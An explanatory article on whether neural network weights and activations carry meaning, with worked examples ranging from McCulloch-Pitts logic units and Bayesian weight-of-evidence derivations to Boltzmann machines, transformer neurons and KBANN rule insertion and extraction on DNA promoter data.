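# What the weights and activations of a neural network mean, and whether they can be read off or set by hand

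## Weights, biases and activations, and what it is to ask for their meaning

An artificial neural network turns inputs into outputs by a long series of multiplications and additions. It might take the brightness values of a photograph and produce a label, or take the words of a sentence and produce a guess at the next word. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers inside the network until the outputs are right often enough, without anyone writing rules for getting from input to output. Whatever the network has learned about photographs or sentences is stored in those numbers.

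Anyone with a copy of a neural network can print all its weights, biases and activations. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, down to the simple arithmetic of each neuron, but still do not know why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they observe. To ask what the numbers mean is to ask whether any of them, alone or in a group, stands for something in the world, and how a person could find out.

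### One unit, computed by hand

A neural network is made of units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a further number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. A weight determines how strongly one unit affects another, and its sign determines whether an increase in the first unit's activation raises or lowers the second unit's sum. The bias is the value of that sum when all the inputs are zero.

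A unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, might have two weights of 4 and a bias of −6. Its fixed function can be the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that maps any sum z to a value between 0 and 1. If both inputs are 1, the sum is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 and the activation is 0.88. If only one input is 1, the sum is −2 and the activation is 0.12. The table shows the activations for all four cases, both for this unit and for the same unit with its bias changed to −2.

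| First input | Second input | Sum, bias −6 | Activation | Sum, bias −2 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 6 | 0.998 |

Suppose each input gives the truth value of a statement, with 1 for true and 0 for false. With a bias of −6 the unit computes "and", because its activation is high only when both statements are true. With a bias of −2 it computes "or". Both weights are 4 in either case, so a person who looked only at the weights could not tell which one the unit computes. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts worked out units of this sort in 1943, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* uses the same two cases, with a threshold that the sum must exceed instead of a bias.

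Larger networks arrange units in layers. Input units hold the data, output units hold the result, and hidden units lie between them. Hidden units let a network perform some tasks that direct connections from inputs to outputs cannot. For example, a network with a hidden layer can compute "one or the other but not both", which a single unit like the one above cannot do with any choice of weights and bias.

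### How training sets the numbers

Training starts from arbitrary weights and reduces error in small steps. Suppose the two-input unit's weights and bias are all zero, and the target is "and". On the input (1, 1), the sum is 0 and the activation is 0.5, but it should be 1. The delta rule, an early training procedure, changes each weight by the error times the sending unit's activation times a small constant called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. The procedure then moves to the next example, and goes through the whole set many times. Backpropagation extends the idea to hidden units by calculating how much each one contributed to the total error. Nobody assigns a meaning to a weight at any point. People choose what the inputs and outputs encode, but not what the hidden units encode. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky observed in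 *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that nobody specifies what values hidden units should take, even during training.

### Activations pass, weights stay

A network's activations are its state on one particular input, such as the 0.88 in the table for the input (1, 1). They change with the input, while the weights and biases, here 4, 4 and −6, stay the same.

This difference lies behind a slogan of connectionism, the movement in cognitive science that set out to model the mind with such networks. In *The Architecture of Mind*, the psychologist David Rumelhart stated as a constraint on the whole approach that "all the knowledge is in the connections". He reasoned that the states of units allow only very short-term storage, so anything that lasts has to be in the connections. He contrasted this with an ordinary computer, where a processor looks up stored facts. In a network,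 the same connections hold the knowledge and carry out the task, so there is nothing to look up and no separate processor. Even *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, by Fodor and Pylyshyn, who opposed the movement, describes the weights as the network's only form of memory.

The slogan locates the knowledge in the connections but leaves open whether one can point to a single connection and name the piece of knowledge in it. Flusberg and McClelland (2014) argue in *Connectionism and the Emergence of Mind* that neither a single weight nor a set of weights codes for anything in the world, because a weight only determines how activations filter through the network, and many different associations may run through the same weights. They therefore deny that one could read the weights line by line, although Smolensky's comparison of them to the program in a conventional computer might suggest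 that one could. But they accept that the pattern of activation across the internal units represents the current input. Their argument is strongest for networks in which many associations share the same connections, and weaker for the two-input unit, where each weight has one job.

How much a single activation can represent depends on the network's design. In a localist representation, one unit stands for one concept, such as "horse". In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern over many units, and each of those units is also part of the patterns for other concepts. Rumelhart held that in the distributed case we should look for meaning in the whole pattern.

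### Neurons in a transformer

Most of the recent evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result to it, and a final matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token. Transformers have attention layers, which move information from one token's stream to another's, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which work on each token separately. MLP layers consist of hidden units much like the one above, and in a modern network "neuron" refers to one of these units.

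A neuron has input weights, an activation and an output vector. Suppose, for simplicity, that the stream has only three numbers, currently (3, 1, 0). A neuron with input weights (1, −1, 0) and no bias gets the sum 3 − 1 = 2. If its fixed function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, its activation is 2. If its output vector is (0, 0, 0.5), the neuron adds 2 × (0, 0, 0.5) to the stream, which becomes (3, 1, 1). The output vector is the same on every input, and only the activation that multiplies it varies.

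Two neurons in different layers have no direct connection, since everything passes through the stream, but we can calculate the effective weight between them. Suppose the earlier neuron's output weight to the third component of the stream is 0.5, and the later neuron has input weights (0, 0, 4). Each unit of activation in the earlier neuron then adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the later neuron's sum. Elhage and colleagues call such quantities virtual weights and calculate them by multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of another.

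In real models the stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons. Many recent models use gated neurons, which Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe in detail in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, so it computes two sums. It puts one sum through the fixed function, which acts as a gate, and multiplies the result by the other sum to get its activation. Because the other sum can be negative, the activation can be too, and the neuron then subtracts its output vector from the stream instead of adding it.

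### Interpretation maps

Nothing in this arithmetic is about horses or truth. The two-input unit computed "and" only because we supposed that 1 stood for true and 0 for false. Such a supposition is an interpretation map, a stated rule that assigns states or parameters of a network to claims about a domain. If we reverse the map, so that 1 stands for false and 0 for true, the same unit with a bias of −6 computes "or". Its activation is high, which now means false, only when both inputs are false.

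A modeller usually supplies the map from a network's input and output units to what they stand for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a network whose input units stand for features such as "has hooves" or "swims" and whose output units stand for kinds of animal. Hidden units and weights have no such labels, but a map can cover them too. For example, one could interpret the first weight of 4 as how strongly the truth of the first statement supports the conclusion. Flusberg and McClelland compare the modeller's task to using a printed map, which requires first working out how the map relates to the territory. A subway map helps someone travel from Brooklyn to Queens by train but is little use to a driver. Researchers who combine logic with neural networks have formalised this idea of a map in a theory of semantic encodings.

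Once someone has stated a map, it can turn out to be wrong. The claim that the unit computes "and" implies four predictions, one for each row of the table, and is false if any of them fails. The claim "this neuron is about legal matters" can't be tested this way until someone specifies which activations count and what they should predict.

### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks what a neuron means may want to know what makes it active, what it does to the output, or what it stands for. These questions can have different answers for the same neuron.

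A neuron's response condition is a description of the inputs that make it active. Investigators usually find it by collecting the passages of text that activate the neuron most strongly and looking for what they share. To find the neuron's effect on the output, they examine its output vector or use ablation, which means removing the neuron or setting its activation to zero to see what changes.

Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 language models and found many neurons that write to a direction they also detect. In the early-middle layers, most of these neurons strengthen what they detect, while later layers tend more towards neurons that weaken it. For example, a weakening neuron might activate when the stream already points to "review" as the next word. The passages that activate it most strongly would all be ones where "review" is a likely continuation,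 so an investigator might well label it the "review" neuron. That label would correctly describe when the neuron activates but get its effect backwards, since the neuron makes "review" less likely.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model. The neuron adds the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of when the neuron is active does not mention John. The neuron's output looks simple even though the inputs that activate it look like an unrelated mix.

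It more plausibly stands for the name "John" than for any particular John, since the two contexts share a string of letters but no person. Even that interpretation goes beyond what the arithmetic establishes. Hugging Face's *J-Space* lists three requirements for showing that someone has found an internal representation of a concept: a way to identify and interpret it, evidence that it plays a causal role rather than merely correlating with the answer, and evidence that the same representation serves across different contexts and operations. These are sensible requirements, and a response condition alone meets at most the first. Some researchers work without settling what a representation stands for. Gerstner and Schütze treat the conceptual interpretation as an aid to intuition that their classification does not need. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026)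 first studies what a neuron computes within the network and treats the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary.

### Reading a meaning off and setting one by hand

A person chose the numbers 4, 4 and −6 to compute "and". This is setting a meaning by hand, because the person decides on the interpretation map first and then picks numbers to fit it. To read a meaning off, an investigator starts with numbers that already exist, usually from training, and looks for a map under which they make sense.

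The two-input unit shows how setting weights and biases differs from reading them, even where both are easy. If an activation above 0.5 counts as true, which is the same as a sum above zero, the unit computes "and" when the bias is negative, each weight plus the bias is negative, and both weights plus the bias are positive. Weights of 5.1 and 3.8 with a bias of −5.6 meet these conditions, and training might well produce untidy values like these. Someone setting the numbers by hand can choose any values that meet the conditions, but someone reading them has to recognize that 5.1, 3.8 and −5.6 compute "and", and decide whether the difference between 5.1 and 3.8 means something or is an accident of training.

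Reading the weights and setting them by hand both get harder as a network grows. Even a small network with 100 input units and 100 output units has 10,000 connections, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls quite tedious to set by hand. Success at one task also does not ensure success at the other. A hand-built network proves that weights can carry a certain meaning, but does not show whether training ever produces such weights. Someone who reads one neuron accurately may still not know which numbers to change to give the network a new fact.

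Researchers have given six main answers to what carries meaning in a network. The first is that weights are strengths of evidence, and the second is that they are logical rules. The third is that only whole patterns of activation have meaning. The fourth is that directions in the space of activations have meaning. These directions could outnumber the neurons if the superposition hypothesis is right that networks represent extra features by letting directions overlap. The fifth is that single neurons have meanings, and the sixth is that components of the weight matrices do. Defenders of these answers disagree on whether readings of the parts add up to a reading of the whole, whether people can write meanings in by hand, and whether only one reading is right.

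## The view that weights are strengths of evidence

This view treats a unit as a hypothesis and its inputs as evidence. An input with a positive weight counts for the hypothesis, an input with a negative weight counts against it, and the size of the weight is how much the input counts. One argument for this view is that, under one assumption about the inputs, a sigmoid unit with suitable weights and bias outputs exactly the probability that Bayes' rule gives for the hypothesis. In *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, McClelland (2013) uses this result to reconcile Bayesian and connectionist models of perception.

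### From Bayes' rule to a weighted sum

Let H be the hypothesis that a patient has a certain disease, and let x₁ to xₙ be signs of the disease, each either present (1) or absent (0). For each sign, p is the probability of finding it if H is true, and q is the probability of finding it if H is false. The odds of H are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In this form, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

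odds of H after the evidence = odds of H before × P(evidence | H) / P(evidence | not H)

The assumption is that the signs are independent given H, and also independent given not-H. Once we know whether the patient has the disease, learning about one sign tells us nothing more about the others. The ratio on the right then splits into one factor per sign, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A sign that is present adds ln(p/q) to the log-odds, and a sign that is absent adds ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]. One expression covers both cases:

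ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] + x · ln[p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))]

If x is 0, only the first term remains. If x is 1, the factors (1 − p) and (1 − q) cancel, which leaves ln(p/q). Adding up over all the signs gives

log-odds of H = bias + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

where each weight is ln[p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))] and the bias is the prior log-odds of H plus the sum of all the terms ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]. This is the sum that a unit computes, and the sigmoid converts log-odds back into a probability. Minsky and Papert (1968), in *Linear Separation and Learning*, derive the same kind of formula for choosing between classes. They call it "astounding" that a linear rule achieves the lowest error rate possible under these conditions.

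Suppose that 1 patient in 100 has the disease. Fever occurs in 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't, and a rash occurs in 50% and 5%, respectively. The weight for fever is ln 36 = 3.58, the weight for rash is ln 19 = 2.94, and the bias is −4.60 − 1.50 − 0.64 = −6.74. The table gives the results, calculated from unrounded values.

| Fever | Rash | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
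| 0 | 0 | −6.74 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 1 | −3.80 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0 | −3.16 | 0.041 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.21 | 0.447 |

Counting people gives the same answer. Out of 100,000 people, 1,000 have the disease, and 400 of those have both signs. Of the other 99,000, 495 have both signs. So 400 of the 895 people with both signs have the disease, a proportion of 0.447.

The weight of 3.58 is larger than the ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 that a fever adds to the prior log-odds. An input of 0 sends nothing through its connection, so the bias must already include the 1.50 that a missing fever subtracts. When there is a fever, the weight has to cancel that 1.50 and add 2.08, so it measures the full difference in log-odds between finding a fever and finding none.

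Even in this ideal case, nobody could work out the original probabilities from the unit. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019) proves that a given set of such probabilities determines a single set of weights, but different sets of probabilities can give the same weights. If fever occurred in 90% of patients with the disease and 20% of the others, its weight would still be ln 36. If the prior were also about 0.018 instead of 0.01, the bias and every output would be the same too. The weight measures how strongly fever favours the disease compared with no fever, but not how common fever is.

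### From code-breaking to networks of hypotheses

Statisticians call ln(p/q) the weight of evidence. As the statistician Good recounts in *Weight of Evidence*, Alan Turing was multiplying odds by p/q in 1941 to break codes at Bletchley Park. Turing proposed the "ban" as the unit for the base-10 logarithm of p/q. A tenth of a ban, the deciban, is about the smallest difference in evidence that a person can perceive. In the example above, a fever is worth 9 decibans and a rash 10.

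Good gives the example of a die that may be loaded so that it shows a six one third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, which is 3 decibans, and any other result multiplies the odds by 4/5, which is about −1 deciban. The decibans from successive throws add up because the throws are independent whether or not the die is loaded. Good also credits Marvin Minsky and Oliver Selfridge with arriving at the same definition independently in 1961.

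Hinton and Sejnowski (1983), in *Optimal Perceptual Inference*, applied the idea to machine vision. Each unit in their networks is a hypothesis about an image, and each accepted hypothesis is evidence for or against others. They began with ln(p/q) as the weight and found two problems. Absent evidence had no effect, and the weight from one hypothesis to another generally differed from the weight in the opposite direction, although their method of settling on an interpretation called for equal ones. They solved both problems by moving the effect of absent evidence into the bias, as in the derivation above. The weight then becomes

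ln[P(both true) × P(neither true) / (P(only the first true) × P(only the second true))]

which is the same whichever hypothesis comes first. For fever and the disease, the four probabilities are 0.008, 0.891, 0.099 and 0.002, and the formula again gives ln 36.

### The room network

In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (1986), Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues used this formula to build a whole network. They asked two people to imagine an office and say which of 40 descriptors applied to it, such as "ceiling", "oven", "sofa" or "very small". They then asked about a living room, a kitchen, a bathroom and a bedroom, and repeated the round until they had 16 descriptions of each kind of room, 80 in all. The network had one unit for each descriptor and no hidden units. They calculated each weight, without any training, from how often two descriptors applied together and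 how often only one of them did, after slightly adjusting the data to bring out certain points.

To run the network, they held "ceiling" and one other unit at 1 and let the rest update one at a time, each moving towards 1 if its total input was positive and towards 0 otherwise. When they held "oven" at 1, the network gradually turned on "sink", "refrigerator", "small", "toaster" and other descriptors of a typical kitchen. Forty on-off units have about a trillion possible states, but from any single descriptor the network ended in one of five, each corresponding to a kind of room, although no unit stood for "kitchen" or "bedroom". When they held both "bed" and "sofa" at 1, the result was a large bedroom with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace.

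This case is about as favourable to the evidence view as any could be, because every unit has a name and anyone can explain the strong positive weight between "refrigerator" and "stove" from the descriptions. But the biases don't quite match the derivation, because Rumelhart and colleagues set each one to the prior log-odds alone, without the terms for absent evidence. Doing the same for the disease unit would make its bias −4.60 and raise its output for a patient with both signs from 0.447 to 0.87. This does little harm to their demonstration, because they interpret the states the network settles into and do not treat its activations as exact probabilities.

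Some of the weights also depend on a minimum probability that the researchers chose, about 0.00001. Without a minimum, the formula gives minus infinity for two descriptors that never occur together. Suppose "oven" applies to all the kitchens and nothing else, and "bathtub" to all the bathrooms and nothing else. The weight between them is then about −8.8. With a minimum of 0.001, it would have been −4.2. The sign of such a weight reflects what people said about rooms, but half its size may come from the choice of minimum.

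### When two inputs carry the same evidence

A larger problem is that this view assumes the pieces of evidence are independent. In the room network, "window" and "drapes" almost always go together, so adding the support from each counts nearly the same evidence twice.

Suppose a clinic enters each patient's fever twice, so that the disease unit has two identical inputs. If someone gives both copies the full weight of 3.58 and leaves the bias alone, the output for a patient with fever and rash rises from 0.447 to 0.967. If they also add another −1.50 to the bias for the second copy, as the formula requires, the output is still 0.87. The correct output remains 0.447, because recording the fever twice doesn't make the patient more likely to be ill.

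Training would correct the output, since a unit that double-counted fever would keep making errors. But the output depends only on the sum of the two weights, which has to be 3.58, so the weights could be 1.79 and 1.79, 3.58 and 0, or 5.00 and −1.42. Someone reading the last pair one weight at a time would conclude that the second record of a fever is evidence against the disease.

The pair of weights that training produces depends on the starting weights. The delta rule changes a weight in proportion to its input, and these two inputs are always equal, so both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. If they start at 0.3 and −0.5, they end at 2.19 and 1.39. The difference of 0.8 comes from the arbitrary starting values and has nothing to do with fever. The sum still has the meaning that the evidence view gives it, but neither weight has a fixed meaning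 on its own.

Signs often overlap partially, though one is rarely an exact copy of another. Minsky and Papert call independence "a most stringent condition". They would expect it when inputs vary because of noise in separate measuring devices, but not when they vary because members of the same class differ. For example, if fever and rash are both more likely in severe cases of the disease than in mild ones, the two signs are dependent even among people who all have it.

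Dependence between inputs can also hide evidence. In an example from the same chapter, the first input is a coin toss. The second input equals the first if the object belongs to class 1 and is the opposite if it belongs to class 2. In both classes, each input alone is 1 with probability 1/2, so p = q and the formula gives both inputs a weight of zero, even though together they identify the class with certainty. No other weights would work either, because telling whether the inputs are the same or different is the "one or the other but not both" problem, which no single unit can solve.

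### Weights that the data set jointly

Hinton and Sejnowski conceded that independence is typically a poor approximation when many hypotheses depend on one another. They therefore stopped calculating weights pair by pair and looked for the set of weights that together best reproduce the probabilities of whole combinations of hypotheses. *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) describes in detail the network that does this, the Boltzmann machine.

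Each unit in a Boltzmann machine is either on or off, and being on means that the system currently accepts the hypothesis the unit represents. The unit adds up its weighted inputs and bias and divides the sum by a number called the temperature. The sigmoid of the result is the probability that the unit turns on. If the network runs long enough, the probability of finding it in a given overall state depends only on that state's energy. The energy is low when the state satisfies the constraints that the weights represent, for example when two units joined by a positive weight are both on. Ackley and colleagues describe a weight as a weak constraint, which the network can violate but which raises the energy when it does. Penalty logic makes the connection between weights and rules explicit.

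To learn, the network first runs with its visible units held to examples from the data, and then runs freely. The learning rule raises the weight between two units if they are on together more often in the first condition than in the second, and lowers it if they are on together less often. The rule uses only the behaviour of those two units, although the best value of each weight depends on all the other weights.

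A weight in such a network does have an exact probabilistic meaning, and it does not require independence. Take two units, hold every other unit fixed, and compare the four possible states of the pair. At a temperature of 1, the weight between them equals

ln[P(both on) × P(both off) / (P(only the first on) × P(only the second on))]

This is the formula from the room network, but with all other descriptors held constant. The weight between "window" and "sofa" would measure what a window indicates about a sofa when we already know whether there are drapes. This answers the objection about double counting, but it makes each weight depend on which other descriptors are in the model, so adding one can alter every existing weight.

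The same formula shows why the weights on the two copies of fever have no fixed values. When the first copy is 1, the second is never 0 in the data, so the ratio becomes zero divided by zero. The data cannot determine what the second copy adds because it never varies separately from the first.

Reading a weight as a change in log-odds also requires knowing the temperature. Ackley and colleagues show a trained network with a weight of −30, but they ran it at a temperature of 10, so the weight changes the log-odds by −3, not −30. Such rescaling complicates other readings of weights too.

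### Hidden units

All the weights so far connected hypotheses that somebody had named. To calculate the weight between fever and a hidden unit, we would need to know how often the hidden unit's hypothesis is true when there is a fever. But nobody has said what that hypothesis is, so we can't get the number from patient records. After training, we could count how often the unit is active in patients with a fever, but that count depends on the weights, so it can't be an independent check on what they mean.

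In a small experiment, Ackley and colleagues gave a Boltzmann machine two groups of four visible units and two hidden units. In each of the four cases, one unit in the first group and its counterpart in the second were on. The groups had no direct connection, so information could pass between them only through the hidden units. In all 250 runs, the network learned to use a different on-off pattern of the hidden units for each case, after a median of 110 learning cycles. The four patterns can be matched to the four cases in 24 ways, all equally good for the task. A hidden unit may therefore stand for "case 1 or 2" in one run and "case 1 or 3" in another.

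Defenders can reply that a hidden unit is still a hypothesis, but one the network arrived at by itself. The evidence reading does explain some of the numbers, but only after someone has found out by other means what the hidden units do. In one trained network, a visible unit had a positive bias although it was on in only a quarter of the examples, which would give prior log-odds of −1.10. Both hidden units were off in this unit's pattern, so their being off was evidence for it, and the derivation puts the effect of absent evidence in the bias.

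Another reply is to design networks whose weights are always statistics. One example is the Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Network, which *A Reconfigurable Stream-Based FPGA Accelerator for Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Networks* (2025) implements in hardware. Each of its weights, including those into the hidden layer, is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two units are active together and how often they would be if they were independent. We therefore know what each weight measures, but a weight into a hidden unit describes the network's own activity and doesn't establish what the unit represents. Double counting also returns, because two copies of an input would each get the full weight. Weights calculated in pairs are easier to read than weights fitted jointly, but they give worse answers when the evidence overlaps.

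Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, interprets hidden units using Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability that allows some belief to remain uncommitted. In this interpretation, each hidden unit's activation is a piece of evidence about the possible classes, and the output layer combines the pieces. This distinguishes a lack of evidence from a conflict between strong pieces of evidence, which can both produce an output of 0.5. A hidden unit can then be described by the classes it supports without being named, but this doesn't explain what in the world makes it active. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) uses Good's weight of evidence to explain a model's predictions without interpreting each internal weight.

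*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) extends the view to transformers. It presents a formally verified proof that a transformer with sigmoid units carries out a weighted form of belief propagation, a method of combining probabilities by passing messages between connected variables. The proof holds for any weights, including random ones, so an interpretation map is still needed to determine which claims about the world the variables stand for.

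In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), small trained transformers matched the exact Bayesian probabilities to within a fraction of a bit on two tasks where the researchers could calculate the right answer. In one task, the models had trained on sequences of length 20, and their error grew only gradually at lengths 30 and 50. When the researchers removed attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) one at a time, they found that a single head in the first layer was especially important, while many later ones were partly redundant. These results are good evidence that a trained network as a whole can weigh evidence correctly, but they do not show that its individual weights have the kind of meaning that 3.58 has in the disease unit, since many different sets of weights could produce the same probabilities.

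## The view that weights are logical rules

On the view that weights are logical rules, each unit stands for a statement, and its weights and bias determine which other statements make it true. A unit that weighs evidence outputs a probability, but multiplying its weights and bias by ten moves every probability towards 0 or 1, so the unit behaves like a rule with definite conditions. For example, weights of 40 and 40 with a bias of −60 give a sum of 20 when both inputs are true and −20 or less otherwise, so the output is close to 1 only when both inputs are true.

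In 1943, McCulloch and Pitts treated their units, which are either on or off, as logical connectives. Besides "and" and "or", a unit can compute "not". With one weight of −4 and a bias of 2, its sum is 2 if the input is off and −2 if it is on. These three connectives can express any formula of propositional logic, the logic of whole statements, so a network with enough units can compute any such formula. "One or the other but not both" needs only two hidden units, one for "or" and one for "and". The output unit turns on when the "or" unit is on and the "and" unit is off.

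### Turning rules into weights

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, describe KBANN, a system that writes a set of rules into a network and then trains the network on examples. A rule consists of a conclusion and its conditions, such as "flies if bird and not penguin". KBANN has an input unit for each basic fact, a hidden unit for each intermediate conclusion and an output unit for each final conclusion. It sets the numbers using a constant w, usually 4:

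- Each condition that must be true gets a weight of w.
- Each condition that must be false gets a weight of −w.
- If all the conditions must hold, and P of them are positive, the bias is −(P − ½)w.
- If any one of several conditions is enough, the bias is −w/2.

(Towell and Shavlik subtract the bias instead of adding it, so their biases have the opposite sign.)

When all the conditions of an "and" rule hold, the sum is Pw − (P − ½)w = w/2. Each condition that fails, whether positive or negated, lowers the sum by w, so a single failure takes it to −w/2. In "flies if bird and not penguin", only "bird" is positive, so P is 1. With w = 4, the weights are 4 for "bird" and −4 for "penguin", and the bias is −2.

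| Bird | Penguin | Sum | Activation of "flies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |

The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Rewrite the rules so that a conclusion with several rules has a separate unit for each rule that has more than one condition.
2. Create the units and set their weights and biases as above.
3. Number each unit by its level, the length of the longest path to it from an input.
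4. Add further hidden units, if the user asks for them.
5. Add input units for facts that the rules leave out but an expert thinks relevant.
6. Connect all the units in neighbouring levels that are not yet connected, with weights of zero.
7. Add a small random number to every weight and bias, which prevents problems that symmetry would cause in training.

Without the rewriting in step 1, a mix of conditions from different rules could trigger a conclusion. Suppose a conclusion follows from conditions 1, 2 and 3 together, or from 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. If all seven conditions fed one unit with equal weights, any bias that let 1, 2 and 3 turn it on would also let 1, 3, 4 and 7 turn it on, although that combination satisfies neither rule.

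The translation is exact if activations are exactly 0 or 1, but with w = 4 they can be as far off as 0.12 and 0.88. Suppose a rule requires five intermediate conclusions, and all five are true, each with an activation of 0.88. The sum is then 5 × 4 × 0.88 − 18 = −0.4, so the unit's activation stays below 0.5 even though all its conditions hold. A larger w fixes this. With w = 10, the five activations are 0.993 and the sum is 4.7.

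KBANN's rules cannot contain variables, so it cannot represent "x is y's grandparent if x is a parent of a parent of y" as a single rule for all people. The rules also cannot be circular, with two conclusions that each depend on the other.

### What training did to the rules

Towell and Shavlik credit McCulloch and Pitts, and the logician Stephen Kleene, with the idea of translating rules into units. Their own contribution was to train the resulting networks. They tested KBANN on recognizing promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes and bind the protein RNA polymerase. Each example was a sequence of 57 nucleotides (the "letters" A, G, C and T), and 53 of the 106 examples were promoters.

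The rules came from the biological literature. They required a promoter to have "contact" and "conformation", and contact required two binding sites, called minus-35 and minus-10 after their distance from the start of the gene. Each site had four alternative patterns, such as TATAAT at a certain position. Applied strictly, the rules recognised none of the 53 promoters.

After training, the network did much better. The data set's description, *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier, 1987), lists the errors that five methods made on 106 examples. Each example was tested in turn, and the methods that learn were trained on the rest. KBANN made 4 errors, an ordinary network trained by backpropagation made 8, a biologist's hand-made method made 12, a method that compares each sequence with its nearest neighbours made 13, and a decision tree made 19.

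The inserted weights carried usable information about promoters, so KBANN's advantage did not come only from its arrangement of units. Towell and Shavlik built networks with the same arrangement but random weights, and these did worse than KBANN and no better than ordinary networks. The researchers also tested KBANN with deliberately corrupted rules. It still did better than an ordinary network when they added one irrelevant condition for every two existing ones, but reversing 30% of the conditions made it do worse than a network that started with no rules.

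KBANN's advantage was largest when examples were scarce. It needed about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. Another DNA task was to find the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. KBANN also led at first on this task, but fell two percentage points behind after training on the largest set of examples. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the initial rules may have kept the network from finding a better solution.

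Inserted rules can be hard to revise through training. With the usual squared error, backpropagation changes a sigmoid output unit's weights in proportion to a(1 − a), where a is the activation. This factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when a is 0.99, so a wrong output close to 0 or 1 leads to little correction. KBANN therefore measures error with cross-entropy instead, which removes the factor at the output.

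Training mostly made the promoter rules less strict. The looser rules are naturally written as M-of-N rules, which hold when at least M of their N conditions hold. An "and" rule has M = N, and an "or" rule has M = 1. In a unit whose weights all equal w, the bias for an M-of-N rule is −(M − ½)w. The rule for TATAAT has six conditions that must all hold, so with w = 4 its bias is −22. Raising the bias to −14 changes the rule to "at least four of these six nucleotides", and training can do this gradually because only the bias has to change.

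In *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, Ortega showed how much this kind of change alone achieves without training a network. He removed the conformation condition and reduced the number of matches each binding-site pattern required.

| Version of the rules | Correct out of 106 | Promoters missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| No conformation condition | 57 | 49 | 0 |
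| One mismatch allowed | 78 | 28 | 0 |
| Two mismatches allowed | 99 | 6 | 1 |
| Three mismatches allowed | 90 | 0 | 16 |

Ortega chose the best number of mismatches using all 106 examples, so 99 correct is an upper limit for this method. When he instead chose the number using 85 examples and tested it on the other 21, accuracy averaged 92.5%, close to the 93.4% in the table. The biologists' patterns were therefore nearly right, but real promoters seldom match them perfectly.

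### Reading the rules back out

The obvious way to find a network's rules after training may have changed them is to search each unit for every combination of inputs that is sure to turn it on, and record each combination as a rule. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, limited such a search and still got more than 300 rules for each DNA task.

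Their alternative, MofN, assumes that inputs with similar weights are interchangeable. For each unit it

1. groups the connections with similar weights,
2. replaces each weight by its group's average,
3. deletes groups that never make a difference to whether the unit turns on,
4. retrains the biases while holding the weights fixed,
5. writes the result as a rule with weighted conditions, and
6. simplifies the rule where it can.

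Suppose a unit has three strong inputs whose weights average 6.1, four weak inputs whose weights average 1.1, and a bias of −11. Any two strong inputs add up to 12.2, which is enough to turn the unit on. One strong input and all four weak ones add up to only 10.5, so the weak inputs never affect whether the unit turns on. The seven weights can therefore be replaced by the rule that the unit turns on when at least two of the three strong inputs are on.

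The method reduced the trained promoter network's roughly 3,000 connections to a short set of rules. These rules required only the two binding sites for a promoter and no longer included the conformation condition. A different system, which revised the rules directly without a neural network, also dropped that condition, and Ortega reports that an expert in the field supported its removal. Under one of the new rules, a minus-35 site is present if at least three of five nucleotides match. Others are harder to read because they compare a weighted count of several patterns with a threshold, and Towell and Shavlik themselves call the rules "somewhat murky".

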